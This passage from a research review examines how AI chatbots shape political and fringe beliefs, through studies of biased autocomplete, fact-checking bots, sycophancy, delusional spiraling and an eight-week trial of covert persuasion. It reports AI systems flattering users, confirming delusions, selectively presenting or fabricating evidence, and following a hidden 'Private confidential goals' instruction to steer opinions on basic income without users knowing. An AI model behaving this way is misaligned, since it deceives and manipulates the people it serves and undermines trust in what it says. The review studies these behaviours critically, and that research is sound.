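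About 30% of the participants who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their attitudes were still closer to the model's position. People who reject pro-testing suggestions are probably more likely to oppose testing already, which should have made this group's average opinion more hostile to testing. The shift in this group is therefore stronger evidence than it may appear.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of those who received suggestions moved toward the model's position, while the opinions of those who wrote without them stayed the same.

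Few participants noticed the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to work.

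The experiments were not designed to show why opinions moved, but Williams-Ceci mentions several possibilities. People may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, or infer their attitude from the text in front of them. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. If either of the first two explanations is right, an assistant could influence the student more by drafting the presentation than by answering a question about immigration figures, even if both texts mentioned the replacement theory in the same words.

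These suggestions took clear positions, such as that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The participants wanted help with an essay, but the researchers had told the model to take a side, so the half-point shift does not estimate the effect of an unmodified assistant. The experiments also measured only immediate effects. Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but this assumes that the shift would last until election day and change votes.

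### Chatbots compared with web search

People who don't ask a chatbot about politics may search the web instead, and the pages they find can also be slanted or wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's trial, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbots with web search. The researchers asked 1,147 British residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

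Doing research made participants believe true statements more and false ones less, whether they used a chatbot or search. The improvement was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between the two tools was only 0.02. Participants who used a chatbot finished 6% to 10% faster.

The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends on both sides beyond the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible (within 0.05 of zero). The trial therefore makes it unlikely that chatbots are much worse than search for political knowledge, but it can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

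Researching the topics also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and the effect was again about the same for both tools. If the chatbots had a latent slant on these topics, it moved people no further, on average, than the web pages they found themselves. This comparison is a useful check on the history experiment, where the alternative was a single Wikipedia text.

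In a separate study with 1,711 participants, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to flatter users and support their existing beliefs, and another to argue for a randomly chosen set of policy opinions using only accurate information. Neither version's results differed detectably from those of standard GPT-4o.

This is surprising, because other chatbots told to persuade have moved opinions by 10 points or more. The restriction to accurate information may be part of the reason. The main measure was also belief in factual statements, while the model was arguing for opinions such as stricter limits on immigration. The study did measure political opinions, but the side the model argued for was chosen at random. If the model moved half of its users to the left and half to the right, the average would stay the same, and the statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe does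 not separate the two directions. The version that supported users' existing beliefs could also have pushed people apart without changing the average. The results from the altered prompts are therefore better evidence about factual knowledge than about persuasion.

A few of the false statements were fringe claims, such as that 5G mobile networks spread COVID-19 or that the vaccine increases a person's chance of dying. Most were ordinary errors about prisons, energy or migration, so the average result is weak evidence about belief in the fringe claims.

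The researchers classified as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, an item that closely resembles those on the student's list. A participant could correctly agree that some scientists have claimed this and still think those scientists are wrong.

### Fact-checks from chatbots on X

People who ask for a fact-check have already seen a claim and want to know whether it is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the Grok and Perplexity accounts between February and September 2025. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity.

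The two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from how hard the posts are to judge. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the humans more often than the account on X did.

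*@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

The same correction of a fringe claim can work for one group and fail for another because of who appears to be speaking. This could matter for Grok, whose link to Elon Musk and 2025 incidents are widely known. Chatbot verdicts may also displace other checks. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend.

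### Fact-checkers with a political identity

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether a fact-checker's politics matter. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. One used outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC and wrote from a left-leaning viewpoint, while the other used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and wrote from a right-leaning one. Both had to begin with a verdict and cite professional fact-checkers where possible.

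Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people discussed four headlines with each chatbot. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight headlines. Most liberals (89%) chose the left-leaning one, but only 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

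| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, chatbot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, chatbot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference, although in the first experiment, trust in true headlines that clashed with a participant's views rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines. The partisan split over Grok does not necessarily contradict this, because a list of news sources is a weaker cue than a famous brand. Participants also had to talk with the chatbot, whereas people on X can scroll past a verdict from a source they dislike.

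Wrong verdicts were more worrying, because in the first experiment calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about as much as calling it true raised that trust. With effects of that size, a chatbot that was wrong about half of all true headlines would leave average trust in them unchanged. These two chatbots identified true headlines correctly at least 80% of the time and false ones at least 85% of the time, partly because they could consult professional fact-checkers.

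An earlier general-purpose system, ChatGPT, did far worse. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that its fact-checks did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT labeled true headlines as true only 15% of the time in that experiment. It had no web search, and participants saw screenshots instead of talking with it.

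He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected. The headlines that the chatbots got wrong may also have been unusually confusing, so reactions to them might not be typical.

### Why the effects differ so much

The amount of slant explains part of the variation. A default history summary that differed from Wikipedia's mainly in emphasis moved opinion by 0.14 SD. Search summaries that stressed only harms or only benefits moved it by about 0.25 SD. The writing assistant, which kept suggesting arguments for one side while people wrote their own, produced a larger shift than the history summary on the same five-point scale. In the AI Security Institute's trial, participants could ask their own questions or choose their own pages, and neither tool had an obvious slant.

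How much an answer changes a belief also depends on the kind of belief. Trust in a headline moved by up to a quarter of the scale after one conversation, but a person who has just read a headline has little else to go on. Views about strikes or the death penalty draw on years of experience, so one accurate summary should move them less. Belief in the replacement theory has elements of both, because a user may know nothing about the theory itself and still have firm views on immigration and race.

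None of these experiments put an extremist-adjacent claim into an answer about something else. In the closest case, a chatbot explicitly called false headlines true, but participants had asked about those headlines. The student asked for a number, and the answer did not say whether the theory was true.

An inconclusive answer may or may not do harm. When a chatbot said it could not verify a false headline, trust in the headline fell by about half a point or more. Unlike the student's list, "unverifiable" gives readers a reason to doubt the claim, as the doubtful hedges did in the repetition experiments.

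## Agreement with the user: a formal model, experiments and case reports

Sometimes the user brings up the fringe claim. The student might hear the replacement theory from a relative and type, "It does look planned, doesn't it?" If the assistant agrees, the student seems to have heard the claim from two independent sources, although the assistant's answer depended on how the student asked.

### How training on approval produces agreement

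*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces such agreement to the stage of training that rewards answers people like. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model gives those answers higher scores, and training makes the assistant agree more, even with false claims.

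In an idealized version of this process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. If it had initially agreed 1% of the time, it would reach only 2.7%. Approval training should therefore do the most damage where the model does not already answer consistently, which is more likely with a new rumor than with a theory that people have debunked for decades.

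A reward model does not have to favor agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that validate a claim or take over a decision for the user. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did little to change the share of such answers.

OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

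### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

In "delusional spiraling", a person becomes very confident of an outlandish belief over a long series of chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, then uses a computer simulation to examine whether sycophancy could cause such a spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly. The study had no human subjects, and its simulated user is a set of probability calculations.

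In one example, the user starts out giving a 50% chance that vaccines are safe and a 50% chance that they are dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. In every round, the user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and in the first version of the model it can make the evidence up.

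The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose the user voices doubts about vaccines and the chatbot reports evidence of danger. Such evidence would have a 60% chance of turning up if vaccines were dangerous and a 40% chance if they were safe, so the user's belief that they are dangerous becomes:

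0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The user is now more likely to voice doubts in the next round. If that happens and the chatbot again supplies evidence of danger, the belief becomes:

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

The user becomes more than 99% confident of the danger once replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by twelve. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users spiraled into the false belief, while the others moved toward the true one on equally worthless evidence. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

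Chandra and colleagues then made the chatbot report only true evidence, while still letting it choose which piece to mention. Spirals became rarer but did not disappear, because the chatbot could choose whichever of two pieces suited the user. At least one of the two will point to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. A user who voices doubts will therefore get true evidence for those doubts in 64% of replies.

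If the user says that vaccines are safe, the same chatbot reports evidence of danger only when both pieces of evidence point to danger, which happens 16% of the time. For an undecided user, the two cases average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But users voice their doubts about vaccines more often as those doubts grow, and once their belief in the danger exceeds about 71%, most replies support it. If the first three replies happen to report danger, the user's belief rises to 77%.

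Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. The user could then estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discount its replies. Constant sycophancy was easy to spot, so spirals were most common when sycophancy was moderate. The user had more trouble detecting selective truths than made-up claims.

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot and starts undecided, whereas most people start close to rejecting a fringe claim. Someone who gave the false view a 5% chance would voice it in only one message in 20, and would need eight more replies supporting it than opposing it to pass 50%. The simulation can show that a spiral does not require irrational thinking, but its rates do not predict how often real people spiral.

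Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a similar process in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, assuming that the chatbot produces examples as if the user's guess were correct. Each user then becomes surer of their own guess, but the average belief stays the same. If this is right, sycophancy would make both believers and doubters of a fringe claim more certain, without increasing overall belief in it.

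They also tested 557 people on a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the wrong guess has been confirmed. Of the people who saw random examples of the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those who used unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified model also inflated confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic versions did. These results support the proposed mechanism, but people don't have loyalties or earlier opinions about number sequences the way they do about politics.

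### Experiments with agreeing chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version that questioned those views, and a third with the standard model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

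The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. The standard models had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the research. A more extreme attitude is not necessarily a fringe one, since someone who already favored gun control and now favors it more strongly still holds a common opinion.

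In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots presented facts while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the simulation, in which selected true evidence was enough to mislead. Participants also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, much as people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories higher.

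Agreement from AI can also make people surer of themselves in personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about conflicts with other people. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants were more convinced that they were right after a single conversation with a sycophantic model than after one with a model prompted not to be sycophantic. Part of that difference may come from the non-sycophantic model making people doubt themselves. Believing that one was right in a quarrel is also different from believing that a political plot exists.

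Conlon and Schwardmann found that an assistant can be sycophantic and still moderate its users' decisions. Their experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked with a chatbot or decided without one. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who talked with it ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

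A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but still did not push them further apart than having no conversation. This may be because even a slanted answer usually contains some useful facts and counterarguments, or because people expect some flattery and allow for it, unlike the unsuspecting user in the first simulation. The chatbot had a weaker moderating effect on people who used AI less than once a week, which fits the second explanation.

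Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs, so the two results may not conflict. People may prefer about as much agreement as current products provide.

These results are reassuring about ordinary decisions, but less so about a user with an unusual belief who presses the chatbot until it gives in. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered 50 controversial topics, most of them in debates with a chatbot that took a position. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position shifted toward theirs, especially when it had personal information about them. This shift resembles the rising risk scores in ISD's longer conversations.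 A persistent user could mistake it for evidence that their argument was good.

Most of these experiments measured opinions right after a short conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) includes a three-week study, but it concerned people's close relationships, so it does not show whether weeks of agreement would strengthen a political belief.

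### Chatbots posing as political allies or opponents

Agreement may have more influence when it comes from an unexpected source. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their position on an issue they cared about. GPT-4.1 then presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

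The four versions differed in how they affected people's views of others, but not in how they affected people's own positions. Compared with participants whose supposed ally agreed with them, those who met an agreeing opponent saw a gap between the parties on the issue that was 9.6 points smaller, or about a fifth of the starting average. A disagreeing ally reduced the perceived gap by 4.6 points. These two versions also reduced the difference between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one, by 5.3 and 3.1 points respectively.

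The null result for people's own positions has limits. Every group had a political conversation, so the experiment could not detect a shift that all four versions produced equally. Participants also rated their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, which left little room for an agreeing chatbot to raise the rating, though that would not explain why the disagreeing chatbots did not lower it.

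Given this change in perceptions, a chatbot that spoke as a Republican and endorsed the replacement theory might lead a user to overestimate how many Republicans believe it. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and most of the effects they did find were short-lived. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one difference remained. People whose supposed ally had disagreed with them still saw their own party as further from their position.

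### Signs of distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Records of ordinary use can show how often an assistant confirms a doubtful belief when no researcher has set up the conversation. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where the problem could hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales. One of these, "reality distortion potential", concerns whether a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

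| Rating | What the assistant does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or fabricates information | 1 in 1,300 |

The most common mechanism in moderate and severe cases was sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" when users described coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was following them. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. The beliefs involved were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, so these rates do not measure how often Claude endorsed fringe politics.

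The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate conversation rated as severe counts as a match. Small error rates also matter because severe conversations are rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 comes to roughly 1,150 severe conversations. If, hypothetically, the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of the 1,150 would be mistakes.

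Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some appeared to act on the belief by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships.

Conversation logs cannot establish that anyone's belief changed, because nobody measured what these users believed beforehand. A user who says an answer opened their eyes may already have been convinced, or may just be enthusiastic. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it could not track a user's beliefs over time. Sharma and colleagues regard their figure as a probable lower bound because many effects, such as a change of mind the user never mentions, do not appear in a chat, but misread remarks would inflate it. Even a real change could have had another cause, such as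 a video the user had watched.

Users who sent Anthropic feedback rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more favorably than conversations in general, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who send feedback are not typical users, but a developer who trained on their ratings could end up rewarding these answers.

Agreement and flattery are far more common in the chat logs of people who have come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines such logs and reports that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Without logs from similar people who did not spiral, we cannot tell how much the praise contributed to the harm.

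### Extremists who used chatbots

Reports about violent extremists have the same weakness, since the search for chatbot use begins only after an attack. Two short research articles published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) and *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), give overviews of these reports. Their cases fall into two main groups, though one case may belong to both.

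| Case | Reported use of the chatbot | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle bombing | A soldier used ChatGPT before the attack | Tool |
| Palm Springs clinic bombing | The bomber researched explosives | Tool |
| Pirkkala school stabbing, Finland | A 16-year-old used ChatGPT during six months of preparation | Tool |
| Tira knife attack, Israel | A 16-year-old asked about methods of attack | Tool |
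| Foiled jihadist attack, France | A 17-year-old allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare, and claims it was partly responsible for the radicalization | Tool and affirmation |
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged about 5,000 messages with a Replika companion before trying to kill the Queen | Affirmation |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, Canada, 2026 | Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT tracked the shooter's grievances and expressed empathy over several months | Affirmation |

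An attacker who asks a chatbot about explosives usually already intends to attack, so the request reveals little about where the attacker's beliefs came from. Cases in which a chatbot may have affirmed the user are more relevant, but the evidence for them is weak. A lawsuit presents one side's allegations, and a defendant may have reasons to blame a chatbot. Chail believed that his chatbot companion was an angel and that he himself was a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*. His messages cannot show whether he would have acted without the chatbot.

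Allen also describes two incidents without a clear political motive. In one, a man in Connecticut killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Allen stresses that such events are rare and that severe mental illness may make people more vulnerable. John Hinckley, who shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*, which many other people watched without becoming violent.

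A list of attackers cannot show how often people who have such conversations become violent, because it leaves out everyone who had similar conversations and harmed nobody. It also cannot establish a cause. If 60% of people in some age group used chatbots, about 60% of attackers that age would have a chat history even if chatbots had no influence. To detect an influence, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack, and find out whether the conversations came before the beliefs.

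Varga acknowledges that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway, and argues mainly that the authorities cannot see these conversations. Varga founded a company that has developed software to monitor chats for signs of radicalization, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

One of the mechanisms Varga proposes is "incremental normalisation", in which each extreme statement that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next conversation. This is plausible for an assistant that remembers earlier chats, but Varga presents it as part of a theoretical framework and did not measure users' beliefs. Testing it would require following the same people over many conversations.

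*Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, an audit of how chatbots discuss Islamism and jihadism, found that all the systems it tested rejected jihadism, including a Character.ai persona modeled on Sayyid Qutb, whose writings jihadist groups often use. But the questions were neutral and had no follow-ups, so the audit did not test whether the chatbots would agree with a user sympathetic to jihadism.

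## How often it happens in ordinary use, and an eight-week field experiment

In audits and survey experiments, researchers make politics the topic. To find out how often it comes up in ordinary use, they have to look at chatbot conversations in which users choose the subject.

### How often people bring up politics

Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September 2026. About 0.51% of them, or one in 200, were about elections or voting, according to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%, but that category includes academic research and dealings with government services. The student's question about immigration figures would probably count toward the 5.75% but not the 0.51%. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what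 to vote for.

The share of conversations about politics rises sharply around an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They asked for help deciding how to vote much more often in judicial races and ballot measures. Claude's users may not be typical, though. In a February 2026 survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Claude.

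Surveys measure how many people use AI for election information, not how many conversations involve it, and their results vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the share of American adults who have used it this way between 8% and 40%, "depending on how you ask". The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The 8% matches an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,273 adults specifically about the 2026 elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys that found 10% to 15%, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) forecast that 15% of voters would consult chatbots.

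Part of the range probably comes from how often someone must use AI for each survey to count them. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The total could be reported as 2%, 9% or 25%, depending on which answers are included. People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. Only 13% of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues used chatbots for news, but six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Someone who has read such a summary about a candidate might or might not say they had used AI.

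Even if a low share of conversations are about an election, a high share of people can still have at least one. Suppose every conversation has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, regardless of who holds it. Someone who has 16 conversations during a campaign then has about an 8% chance of discussing the election at least once, and someone who has 100 has about a 40% chance. The real share of people is probably lower than this assumption implies, because political conversations probably cluster among people interested in politics.

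Politics comes up far more often when an assistant is part of a social network. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 posts in which X users called on Grok between March and May 2025. Politics was a topic in 38% of these exchanges. Four in five requests were replies in an existing thread, so people were mostly reacting to something they had just read. More than half of all requests asked Grok to provide information or check whether a claim was true.

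Many people used Grok this way, but 76.8% of them called on it only once. The true share is probably lower, because the posts are a sample and some of these people must have tagged Grok in posts outside it. Grok's replies are public, but Bobek and colleagues found that they rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. That limits how many other people would have seen the claims about South Africa that Grok inserted into its replies that May, apart from the few that the news covered widely.

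None of these figures measures fringe claims separately. They show that ordinary users spend most of their time with an assistant on other things, which makes them hard to persuade through it.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues tested how much a company could achieve under these conditions. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, so they could control its instructions. Users could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled.

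Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the product. Those who already used another assistant could give the new one a document describing their preferences. The researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, looking up economic data or fact-checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

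| Group | Participants | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view of basic income | Impressions of autumn |
| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |

For the covert group, the system prompt contained an extra passage headed "Private confidential goals". It told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. When one came up, the model was to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it was not to mention basic income. A user who asked how to budget after losing a job might have received a budget, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make losing a job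 less frightening.

The assistant made the case for basic income to people who had opposed it and the case against it to people who had supported it. The few neutral participants heard one side, chosen at random. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the software removed it before the user saw it.

Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected it to be an easy target for persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

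The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on its home page. All three groups got these additions, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the assistant mention basic income in at least one conversation. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

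The covert group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person. Basic income came up in 3.4% of them, or a little over two per person in eight weeks.

### A tenfold difference

The main comparison used the 2,566 people who answered the final survey and looked at their support for basic income before the arranged conversation. A second measurement after the conversation showed the effect of the open argument.

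| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD, and it was statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to test for a shift in one direction only. The one-point change in support for a monthly payment could easily be due to chance, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point in the eight weeks and no sign of one building up.

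One reason for the difference is that many people never received an argument. Sometimes the assistant brought up basic income but only described it and then hedged. Velez and colleagues therefore counted the people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued the assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points.

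Dividing the average shift by that share gives the shift among the people who received an argument:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

The unrounded figures give 0.068, the estimate from the first section. This calculation attributes the whole shift to people who received a clear argument, so it would overstate the effect if the hedged mentions also changed some minds.

If the covert group had moved less only because some people never received an argument, those who did receive one would have moved by 0.36 SD, as much as people in the open conversation. The covert group's average would then have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times the actual result. So the tenfold difference arose partly because many people received no argument, which roughly halved the effect, and partly because the argument had less effect on those who received one, which reduced it by another factor of about five.

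The models were persuasive enough in a separate experiment before the launch, where one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. But a sentence or two at the end of a reply about something else gives people much less to think about and no particular reason to respond.

### Fading and repeated exposure

Timing probably matters too. The final survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but a remark from the assistant could have been weeks old by then. In the 24 hours before finishing the survey, about 24% of respondents had written something that gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income. The average effect in this group was 0.099 SD, and the estimate for those who received an argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. With a seven-day window, the average effect was 0.059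 SD.

These figures suggest that the effect fades within days, but they are less reliable than the main result. The researchers chose the comparison after the experiment, and the group consists of people who happened to discuss a relevant subject just before the survey. These people may differ from other participants, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as causal.

A pilot during the first weeks provides better evidence about how the effect fades. For nine days in July, the assistant argued to half of the 4,423 participants that social media is good for mental health, and gave the other half a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with it, so almost nobody could miss the message. Opinion moved by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

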